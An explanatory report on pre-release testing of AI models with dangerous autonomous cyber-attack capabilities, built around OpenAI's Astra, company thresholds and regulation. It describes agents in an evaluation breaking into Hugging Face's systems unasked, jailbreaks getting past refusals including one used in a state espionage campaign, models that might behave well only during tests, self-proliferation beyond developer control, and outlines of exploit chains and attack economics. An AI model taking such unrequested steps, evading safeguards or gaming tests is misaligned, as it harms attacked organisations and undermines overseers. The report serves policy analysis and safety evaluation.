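# AI models with dangerous autonomous capabilities and the case for the strictest pre-release testing

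## What the question is and where it came from

Artificial intelligence developers test their most capable models before release, and some of those models can now do harmful work, such as breaking into well-defended computers, with very little human help. How strict the tests should be and whether governments should require them became practical questions in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

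OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in an earlier evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then judged its safeguards sufficient and prepared to release Astra, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

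No US federal law required Astra to pass a test. The country has no single comprehensive law on AI development, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), and an executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government early access to their models. OpenAI agreed to take part, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). The order may be stricter in practice than on paper. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the resulting framework, which the White House had not published, as a de facto licensing system.

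The case raises two questions: which abilities should place a model in the highest-risk class, and why that class, rather than every model or none, should face the heaviest testing. The questions are separate because someone can accept that Astra belongs in a special class and still think its developer is the best judge of what to do about it. Others may want compulsory tests but think that OpenAI drew its line in the wrong place, or around the wrong skill.

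### Models, agents and flaws in software

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, known as parameters or weights, which a developer adjusts by training the model on large amounts of text and computer code. Training usually starts with one simple task, predicting the next word or piece of a word, but the resulting model can do much more. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed translation, summarising, code completion and multi-step reasoning among the things such models already did well. Developers don't program these skills individually, so nobody has a complete list of them.

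A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, added that it must also differ from existing models in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand a novel model less well. Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as one that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted would have to start before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities. The first definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a particular frontier model is dangerous, which testers have to find out.

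An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps. A chatbot can describe how to break into a network but needs a person to do it, while an agent can type the commands, read the error message and try something else. The same weights can therefore be fairly harmless in a chatbot but not in an agent. Anderljung and colleagues compared a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available.

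In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of abusing one. A zero-day is a flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it, so no repair exists when the attack comes. Defenders also look for flaws, so a law that simply banned the skill would take it from them too. In November 2026 OpenAI released a model for defenders, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a tool for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes.

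Developers rely instead on safeguards, which are meant to stop people from misusing a model's abilities and the model from using them without permission. The ones OpenAI described for Astra are typical. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, check for signs of misuse. Monitoring software inspects the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. Access limits reserve the most dangerous functions for approved users. None of these layers is perfect. On OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, leaving about one in twelve for the other layers to catch.

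Most of those layers disappear when a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Classifiers and access limits run on the developer's servers, which a downloaded copy does not need. The developer also cannot recall the copy. Anderljung and colleagues considered open release in general an important public good because it lowers costs and lets outside academics study large models. For the most capable models, they recommended following the example of security researchers, who keep quiet about a flaw until the affected company has had time to fix it.

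### From training to release

The main stages of a model's life are training, internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model) and release to outside users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out protections for each stage: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse once customers have access.

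Shevlane and colleagues had laid out a fuller version of the sequence in 2023. Before a large training run, the developer studies smaller or older models for early warnings. During the run it tests the model at regular intervals, and if a result is bad enough, it should pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. It then releases the model in stages, widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. After release it keeps monitoring the model and tests it again whenever it makes a substantial change.

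In practice, people use models before their official release and modify them afterward. A company's engineers may use a new model to write code, and contractors may try it out, well before release. Anderljung and colleagues thought this blurred the line between development and deployment. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that even internal coding assistants might need testing before use, since a model with the relevant skill could plant subtle flaws in the code it writes. Thieves can also copy the weights before release. After release, customers retrain the model on their own data or connect it to new tools, which can increase its abilities.

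Pre-release testing checks a model at one point in a long process, before it becomes available outside its developer. By then the model may already have been stolen or caused an accident inside the company, and users may discover things after release that the tests missed. Anyone arguing for very demanding tests has to account for both problems.

### How far a model resembles a medicine

Governments already regulate other products more strictly when they could do more harm. In the United States, a company can sell ordinary vitamin tablets without prior approval, but a new prescription drug must first pass clinical trials. For opioids, the law also limits who may make, prescribe and hold them. Sellers of the riskier products must supply the required evidence before the products go on sale.

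Anderljung and colleagues drew this comparison when they discussed licences for frontier models, alongside comparisons with air travel, power generation and banking. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and lighter regulation looks inadequate. They also looked for precedents for control before release, and the best was experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly at all in the United States, even if their builders consider the flights research.

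The comparison with drug trials is weakest when it comes to intended use. A drug trial tests a specific claim, such as that a compound at a given dose lowers blood pressure in certain patients. That claim determines what researchers measure and when they have measured enough. A general-purpose model comes with no such claim. The same model drafts contracts, tutors children and searches code for flaws, and Anderljung and colleagues judged it nearly impossible to test exhaustively for everything such a model might do well. Harm also depends on circumstances that a tester cannot see, since identical persuasive text can be useful inside a company and dangerous when a propagandist uses it.

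Developers find out what a model can do largely after building it. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as they add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or a certain kind of arithmetic, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Some abilities take longer to discover. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance.

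Drugs also have effects their makers didn't expect, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. But a drug's chemical makeup stays the same, whereas a model gains abilities when somebody finds a better way of prompting it. A drug also works the same way whether or not it is in a trial, while Shevlane and colleagues worried that a model able to tell testing from real use could behave well only during tests.

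So, as with medicines, greater potential harm should bring heavier duties. But medicines are approved for a particular use, and that approach does not carry over to AI models, so they need a different basis for approval. Shevlane and colleagues proposed starting from the worst case. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. A tester following this rule does not need to guess what customers will want the model for, but the rule will also catch models that nearly everybody uses harmlessly.

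### Where the idea came from

That proposal dates from May 2023. Its 21 authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers. Companies already tested models for properties such as bias and truthfulness. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add tests for much larger risks, roughly those that could cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They asked for evaluations of both what a model is able to do (capability) and how likely it is to do it (propensity). Their list of nine dangerous capabilities included cyber-offence, help with acquiring weapons, deception, building new AI systems and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation roughly means that a model escapes its developer's control and runs further copies of itself or other AI systems on computing power it has obtained for itself.

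"Model evaluation for extreme risks" acknowledged that little such testing existed. A small group called ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before release, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on some cybersecurity tasks and on buying chemicals, and the market for outside auditors was undeveloped. The paper called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that people might trust a passed test too much.

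In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued for government involvement. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably keep a deployed model from causing harm, and the abilities spread fast. They based the third reason on cost. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 and running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse a model than could make one. They cited LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared only with approved researchers but whose weights were on public websites within a week.

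From this they concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They wanted safety standards, a duty to keep regulators informed, and a means of enforcement, possibly including licences for release or even development. They also recognised that regulation carried risks. Early rules could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and prove hard to change, burden small firms and entrench large ones, and a regulator without its own experts might be captured by the industry. The paper is a set of proposals by 24 people, who did not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Several worked for companies the proposals would regulate.

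Anderljung and colleagues observed that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, and they thought licensing could be excessive for those models. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI claims that the first point is no longer true for one kind of ability. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, but a company has no obvious commercial reason to invent a result that obliges it to delay a release, though a reputation for very powerful models does help to sell them.

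The companies' voluntary policies came after the papers and before Astra. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which stricter protections begin. Eight set conditions for halting development.

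OpenAI's version has two such levels. "High" covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model at that level. "Critical" covers abilities that open new routes to severe harm with no ready precedent, and the company must have safeguards during development too, regardless of whether it plans to release the model. The Astra designation therefore affected training as well as the launch date.

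Under such a policy, the company sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and decides what the results mean. Within ten days of the designation, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself wanted compulsory rules based on capability, with independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment. By early December, Congress had three proposals that would have let the government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), but it had passed none of them.

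## What makes a capability dangerous and autonomous

OpenAI's description of the skill that put Astra in its highest class combines claims about how much damage the skill could do, how well defended the targets are, and how little help the model needs. Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false.

A workable definition of a dangerous autonomous capability is the ability to complete a severely harmful task from a high-level goal, without a person supplying the skill or guiding the steps. To apply it, a tester needs to know how bad the harm could be, whether defences exist, how much of the task the model does alone, how often it succeeds, what an attempt costs and how many copies can run at once.

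### The conditions and how they combine

Developers count only very large harms as severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the "High" and "Critical" levels, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Shevlane and colleagues set the minimum at tens of thousands of deaths. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their models are safe, cites a definition of catastrophe that begins at billions of dollars of damage. An attack that did $5 billion of damage would meet that definition but fall far short of OpenAI's dollar threshold. Technical facts can't settle where the threshold belongs, because that depends on which harms people think justify special rules.

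Defences limit how much harm an ability can do. A working exploit can do little damage if nearly every target has already installed the patch. OpenAI considers this when choosing which abilities to track most closely. The harm must be something nobody could have caused at that scale or cost with the tools available around 2021, and it must either happen immediately or have no feasible remedy. OpenAI also requires a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, and a test that closely tracks the potential for that harm.

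Reliability is harder to judge because small error rates compound over a long task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, it succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. At either rate, a model that detects and corrects its mistakes will succeed more often.

Recovering from errors was a weak point until recently. According to the trade news site TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. Agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not get past simple errors. The report appeared in February, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September, so the finding probably no longer holds for the strongest models.

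Low reliability also matters less if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of one success is *c*/*p*. Running 50 copies at once leaves that cost unchanged but allows 50 attempts in the time one copy needs for one. People cannot expand their efforts this easily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the expertise and availability of human operators limit the attacks they assist. A fully autonomous system could attack many targets continuously.

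Severity and autonomy are essential, but a model doesn't have to meet a separate standard for each of reliability, cost and the number of copies, because these can compensate for one another. Together they determine how much a success costs and how long it takes. A model has the capability if somebody could plausibly afford to produce one severe result with the model doing all the skilled work.

### Ability, uplift, propensity and residual risk

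Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model's help, and it can be large even when the model has no autonomy. A chatbot that talks a beginner through making a chemical weapon gives large uplift, although the beginner does all the work. By contrast, an autonomous hacking agent might add little to what a large intelligence service can already do. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members typically set one kind of cyber threshold for help to non-experts and another for attacks that a system can complete by itself.

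Measuring uplift requires specifying who is using the model and what baseline they are compared against. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares what a novice could do with the model against what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if the baseline moved forward with every release, each new model might add only a little to the last, and these small increases could add up to a dangerous level without any one model's measured uplift being dangerous.

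There is less agreement on which attackers to consider. Company policies mostly focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out skilled, well-funded groups, even though the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that those groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one attacker. Autonomous capability is easier to test in this respect because the tester can give the model a goal and see how far it gets without help.

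How a model's propensity matters depends on where the harm comes from. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists three sources: malicious people, misaligned systems (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and system failure. When a malicious person uses a model, the person supplies the intention, and the model's propensity matters mainly because it may refuse. A misaligned system is dangerous because of its own tendencies.

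Researchers have begun to test propensity separately from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers 30 dangerous capabilities across cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the science of evaluating either propensities or capabilities is not fully mature. Retraining a model may also change its tendencies, so a reassuring propensity result may no longer hold.

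Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* borrows two terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A dangerous capability is a hazard. Safeguards reduce the probability that it leads to harm, but the hazard is still there if they fail.

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Google DeepMind defines its capability levels by the danger a model could pose "absent mitigation measures". OpenAI also sets its thresholds by capability, but takes its safeguards into account when it estimates how likely severe harm is in actual use.

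### Why developers should report both results

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that testing a model only with its safeguards, or only without them, gives misleading results. A test without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do with unrestricted access. Attackers could realistically get that access by stealing the weights, finding new jailbreaks, or using the developer's own retraining service to undo the model's refusals. A test with safeguards gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do through the ordinary product, since nobody can try every future jailbreak.

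The value of testing both abilities and refusals is clearest when the results differ. Bowen and colleagues think a model that readily answers dangerous requests but has no dangerous abilities may still be safe to release, though the developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger one. If a model is dangerous but refuses consistently, the developer may be able to offer it through a controlled service while keeping the weights private. A tester who saw only the refusals could not tell this model from a weak, harmless one and might approve it for open release.

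In early 2025, developers rarely published results from dangerous-capability tests both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, while letting customers retrain two versions of it on any data they liked. OpenAI's report on its o1 model came closest to the reporting Bowen and colleagues wanted. Outside testers mostly examined versions with safeguards, perhaps because companies gave them no others.

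Testing a model without safeguards takes some work, because developers often train it to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time. There may be no earlier version that complies with such requests, so Bowen and colleagues wanted developers to build one for testing. They also wanted companies to disclose the results of these tests to approved government bodies, so that regulators could see them without the public getting a guide to misuse.

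### Degrees of autonomy

At the lowest degree of autonomy, a model answers questions and a person does everything else. A more autonomous model carries out single steps, such as scanning a network, and waits for a person to choose the next one. At the next degree, a model completes the whole task from one instruction, choosing its own steps and dealing with whatever goes wrong. At the highest degree, it does things nobody asked for.

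Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. More recent versions borrow from the levels used for self-driving cars. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) proposed six levels for security tools. At Level 2, the AI suggests attacks and a person carries them out. At Level 3, it can run a complete attack in well-defined situations but needs people for unusual ones. At Level 5, it handles every security task in all conditions with no human involvement. He said no system could do this in June 2025 and perhaps none ever would. The definition of a dangerous autonomous capability requires far less than Level 5, since one severely harmful task is enough.

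Mayoral-Vilches defined autonomy strictly, treating anyone who could veto an action as part of the system. His main example was XBOW, an AI tool that reached the top of the leaderboard on HackerOne, where people report security flaws to companies for rewards. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous, but their staff reviewed its reports before submission, partly because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

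This standard is too strict for judging danger, though it makes sense for a customer deciding how closely to supervise a security product. A criminal does not have to comply with HackerOne's policy, and a false report that would embarrass a security company is only one failed attempt for a criminal. The review reflects how XBOW's makers chose to use the tool and does not show that the tool needed them to complete an attack.

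*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a developer can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. Its five levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only watch. An approver, one level below the observer, steps in only when the agent needs permission for something risky. A developer could sell the same model with or without an approval button, so a test of danger should consider the greatest autonomy anyone could get from the model.

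The same caution applies to figures on how autonomous existing systems are. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) classified 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3 of its autonomy scale, most of them running without human approval. Most of the 35 defensive systems were at Levels 0 to 2. The difference may partly reflect how researchers built the systems, because offensive agents often ran in isolated test environments, where nobody needs to approve each action.

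An agent may need exactly the same skills to attack a company unasked as to attack it on instruction. The difference is propensity, so a definition of capability need only cover whether the agent can complete the whole task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents generally do nothing until somebody starts them, so the usual worry is that an agent will take an unrequested step in a requested task, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Such a step can cause harm even when nobody involved is malicious.

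A vague definition of autonomy can also let a developer avoid a safety requirement. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts accused OpenAI in February of omitting required misalignment safeguards when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach the High cyber level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that this model had not shown it.

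The wording of OpenAI's policy gave some support to each side. The policy listed the safeguards for the High cyber level without mentioning autonomy, but the accompanying risk description included the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The policy also classed long-range autonomy as an ability that needed more research and set no threshold for it. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

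### Hard cases

A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them does not meet the definition alone, because a skilled person still has to turn the flaw into an attack. But an agent can contain more than one model. If a second model reliably writes exploits for the flaws the first one finds, the pair may have a capability that neither has separately. Testers should therefore try the model with other tools and models that an attacker could easily get.

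A model that exploits only published flaws would usually fail against a hardened target, which should have installed the available patches. The Frontier Model Forum describes finding unknown flaws as a notable jump from exploiting known ones, and nearly every member's policy treats it as a major marker. But organisations take time to install patches. A model that could build an exploit within hours of a flaw's publication, then run thousands of copies against organisations that had not caught up, might still cause severe harm. The risk depends on how fast the model works and how many important targets are slow to patch.

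Mayoral-Vilches would say that a model that needs a human hint once a day is not fully autonomous. Under the definition used here, the model qualifies if anyone could give the hint, for instance by telling it to try another approach, but not if an expert has to explain how to get past an obstacle, because then a person is supplying the skill. Testers can check by having a beginner give the hints. Even a need for expert hints may not hold an attacker back much, because one expert spending ten minutes on each hint could keep 48 runs going in an eight-hour day.

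The share of work a model does can be a poor guide to its autonomy. The website Just Security reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against roughly thirty targets. That percentage does not show whether the remaining 10% to 20% was routine approvals or the decisions on which the operation depended.

If a model succeeds on average once in 50 runs, and each run costs $10, the expected cost of a success is $500, which is trivial for anyone planning severe harm. The chance of at least one success is about 64% after 50 runs and reaches 95% after 149 runs, which cost $1,490. An evaluation that reported only the 2% success rate would make this model look weak.

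The arithmetic assumes that each run is a fresh chance at the same task. If the 2% is an average over 50 different targets, one easy and 49 impossible, repeated attempts won't help against the 49. The attacker also needs to recognise a success, and failures must not reveal the attack. Both conditions are easy to meet when developing an exploit on one's own copy of the software, but harder inside a company's live network, where 49 failed attempts might alert the defenders. A 2% success rate is therefore much more worrying for finding a zero-day than for a long intrusion.

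**A small specialised model** may not be a frontier model in the general-purpose sense, but it can still meet the definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets its boundary by ability, including ability in specialised domains, with no minimum for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. If a small model can break into hardened systems unaided, its size adds to the danger, because it is probably cheaper to copy and run.

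A model whose safeguards always refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous capability. The group in the 2025 espionage case used a jailbreak to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's agent, and thieves who copied a model's weights could avoid any safeguards that run outside it. A perfect refusal record should count in the developer's favour when it decides how to release the model, but it shouldn't exempt the model from tests that would reveal what happens if the refusals fail.

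### Attackers and defenders use the same skill

These cases don't show whether a model would do more harm than good, because defenders need the same skill to find and repair flaws. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), expects that agents could make cyber defenders much more effective, but warns that the agents' autonomy can introduce new security risks.

Whether this ability does more good or harm depends on facts outside the model. If defenders get it a few months before attackers and use that time well, it might make everyone safer. If the weights leak on the first day, or organisations running old equipment cannot install repairs, it might do enormous damage. A laboratory test can show that Astra is able to exploit a flaw, but not who will reach the flaw first in real use.

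A capability should be called "dangerous" if it could cause severe harm. Its benefits should be weighed afterwards, when deciding who may use the model and under what conditions. If a capability counted as dangerous only when its expected harm exceeded its expected benefit, the definition would be nearly useless for triggering tests, because finding out whether it does depends partly on those tests. Developers would also have a strong incentive to make optimistic forecasts of the benefit.

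A government can require testing on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban. A ban would also deprive defenders of the model, so the government should want good evidence that the harm would outweigh the benefit. Testing a harmless model means the developer loses money and time and defenders may wait longer for a useful tool, but if the requirement misses a dangerous model, that model may reach the public before anyone has examined it properly.

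This difference favours including borderline models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra's preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. It tightened its safety practices in response and confirmed the level only after further evaluation. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, most evaluations also tend to underestimate the worst case. A threshold set exactly where severe harm becomes possible would therefore come too late for some models.

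A low trigger for testing still has to exclude most software. Almost any coding assistant can help an attacker a little, and testing all of them heavily would use up the time of the few people who can run such tests well. The high bar for severity is the main thing that keeps ordinary tools out. Uncertainty about a model's reliability or its need for human hints should count in favour of testing it, but only when there is a plausible route to severe harm.

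## Autonomous exploitation of software vulnerabilities

Testers can check a claim like OpenAI's about Astra fairly directly by having a model attack real software or a simulated network and seeing whether it breaks in. How much a success proves depends on which parts of the attack the model had to do and how well the target was defended.

### From a flaw to a finished attack

An attacker usually starts by looking for a flaw. Most flaws only make a program crash or misbehave, so the attacker must then turn the flaw into an exploit that does something useful, such as running the attacker's own commands. Modern software is built to limit what one flaw can do. A web browser, for example, runs code from websites inside a sandbox, a compartment cut off from the rest of the computer. An attacker may therefore need one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to get the code out. Security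 researchers call this an exploit chain.

A working exploit chain gives the attacker control of one computer, which is rarely the one they want. They then move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions, until they reach a machine or account that lets them achieve their goal, such as copying research data or shutting down a plant. Real attacks often skip stages or return to earlier ones. Many begin with a stolen password and involve no new flaw.

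Suppose an attack takes a specialist 100 hours, split evenly over five stages. If a model takes over one stage, the specialist can mount 1.25 times as many attacks in the same time, and if it takes over four, five times as many. Once the model does all five, the number of attacks is limited by how much computing the attacker can pay for, not by the specialist's time. The attacker also no longer has to be a specialist or find one willing to commit a crime.

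A model that carries out every stage of an attack can also use what it learns late in the attack to revise its earlier choices. If an exploit is unreliable, the model can go back and look for a better flaw. When a model only writes exploits on request, a person has to notice the problem and give it a different flaw to exploit.

### Where companies draw the line

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the obstacles that now limit how many cyber operations an attacker can run. A model could do this by carrying out whole operations on its own against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real attacks. The associated danger is a much larger volume of the attacks that already happen, which could give attackers an advantage over defenders.

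A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, "without human intervention", it can produce working zero-day exploits of "all severity levels" for "many" critical systems that are in real use and "hardened". The second is that, when told only what to achieve, it can invent new ways of attacking "hardened" targets and carry them out "end-to-end". Roughly, the first condition covers the stages up to a working exploit, and the second covers the whole attack.

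OpenAI defines the danger at the Critical level as a single actor causing a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems. Its policy commits the company to halt further development of a model at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI was already rewriting this policy when it designated Astra, but it still used the two conditions from April 2025, except that it dropped "tool-augmented" before "model" in the first. OpenAI's November account of its safety process has no section on thresholds. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers for "cyber offense".

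Other companies set different thresholds. The table paraphrases the main ones that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its other members, as of January 2026.

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person enough extra help, beyond public tools and research, to discover new high-value flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by finding new zero-day exploit chains or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
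| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically compromise, from end to end, a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as full patching and logins that need more than a password |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
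| Microsoft, High | Give a person of low to medium skill meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enable a well-resourced expert to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its entry describes the older version, which covered both models that only help human attackers and models that replace them. Google DeepMind's level also concerns help to attackers. Applying it requires an estimate of how much additional harm would follow in the world, which a company cannot get by testing the model alone. Of the six companies, only OpenAI and Meta define levels purely by what a model does automatically. A model could therefore reach one company's level but not another's.

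The Forum's report lists five abilities that strongly suggest a model has reached a dangerous level, but it does not set a shared threshold. The abilities are planning attacks, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and autonomously attacking a hardened target. A model counts as having any of the first four if it helps a person do the task significantly better than other available tools would. The Forum thinks companies should decide based on the combined evidence of several tests, but it concedes that nobody yet knows exactly which combination is enough.

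### "Hardened", "many" and "without human intervention"

None of these thresholds defines "hardened". Meta comes closest, giving patching and stronger logins as examples. The Forum found little agreement on what counts as a security "best practice", so even a more detailed definition would probably leave room for dispute. OpenAI's two levels make the problem worse, because whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets indicate High, while those against "hardened" targets indicate Critical. A tester who has broken into a well-run company network with two protections missing can't tell from the wording which level the result supports.

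OpenAI made the difference between High and Critical even less clear while preparing for its first High model. It described the High level as covering models that can "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", which is very close to the first condition for Critical. The main remaining difference is that a Critical model can do this in "many" systems and "without human intervention".

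"Many" could mean a large number or a large share. A model that could break into 5% of 1,000 important products could break into 50 of them, which is a large number but a small share. Neither measures harm very well, because one flaw in a browser that hundreds of millions of people use could do more damage than flaws in 50 obscure products.

A strict reading of "without human intervention" would exclude any run in which a person corrected the setup or told the model to keep going. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, uses the looser phrase "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a 40-hour run in which a person stepped in twice. The looser phrase is more consistent with counting a model as autonomous when it needs only hints that a beginner could give.

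*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from 2025, objected to both the High and Critical thresholds. It called the High threshold vague and pointed out that models might greatly help human hackers before they could automate anything. It said the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". If OpenAI's assessment is right, a model met the Critical threshold about 17 months after OpenAI published it.

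### Finding flaws and building exploits

Much of OpenAI's evidence on Astra comes from tests that use already known flaws. One of them, the public benchmark ExploitBench, contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, but no example of how to exploit the flaw. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps, and full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts runs arbitrary commands.

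Astra scored 100%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cyber tasks, scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then completed the task by recalling and exploiting a different published flaw.

To reduce the effect of memorization, OpenAI built a second test set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol on this set. Memorization probably explains some of the drop from 100%, but the scoring may also contribute. OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full success at running commands, which is a harder standard than the earlier best of five attempts with partial credit.

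The 39% figure is more informative, and it is still concerning because a model that can turn newly disclosed flaws into exploits can attack organisations that are slow to patch. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days that were not among the flaws it was given and used them in its exploits. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers.

ExploitGym is a broader benchmark, with 869 known flaws in V8, Linux (an operating system that runs most servers) and other programs. It gives no partial credit. Astra succeeded on 42.4% and Sol on 30.3%. In OpenAI's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 30.4%, about the same as Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Anthropic's model may therefore also reach High under OpenAI's rules, but the evidence is a single test that a competitor ran.

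The first condition for Critical requires zero-days, so tests on known flaws can't show whether a model meets it. OpenAI therefore had Astra attack widely used products, including a browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system, in a laboratory. Astra received a goal, the source code, copies of the software to attack and common research tools. It also had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents at once. OpenAI's security experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

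OpenAI reports that after 29 hours Astra had combined several previously unknown browser flaws into an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. Opening a web page file was enough to let the exploit run commands on the computer. The experts then found that the test browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also built an operating system exploit in at most 12 hours that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

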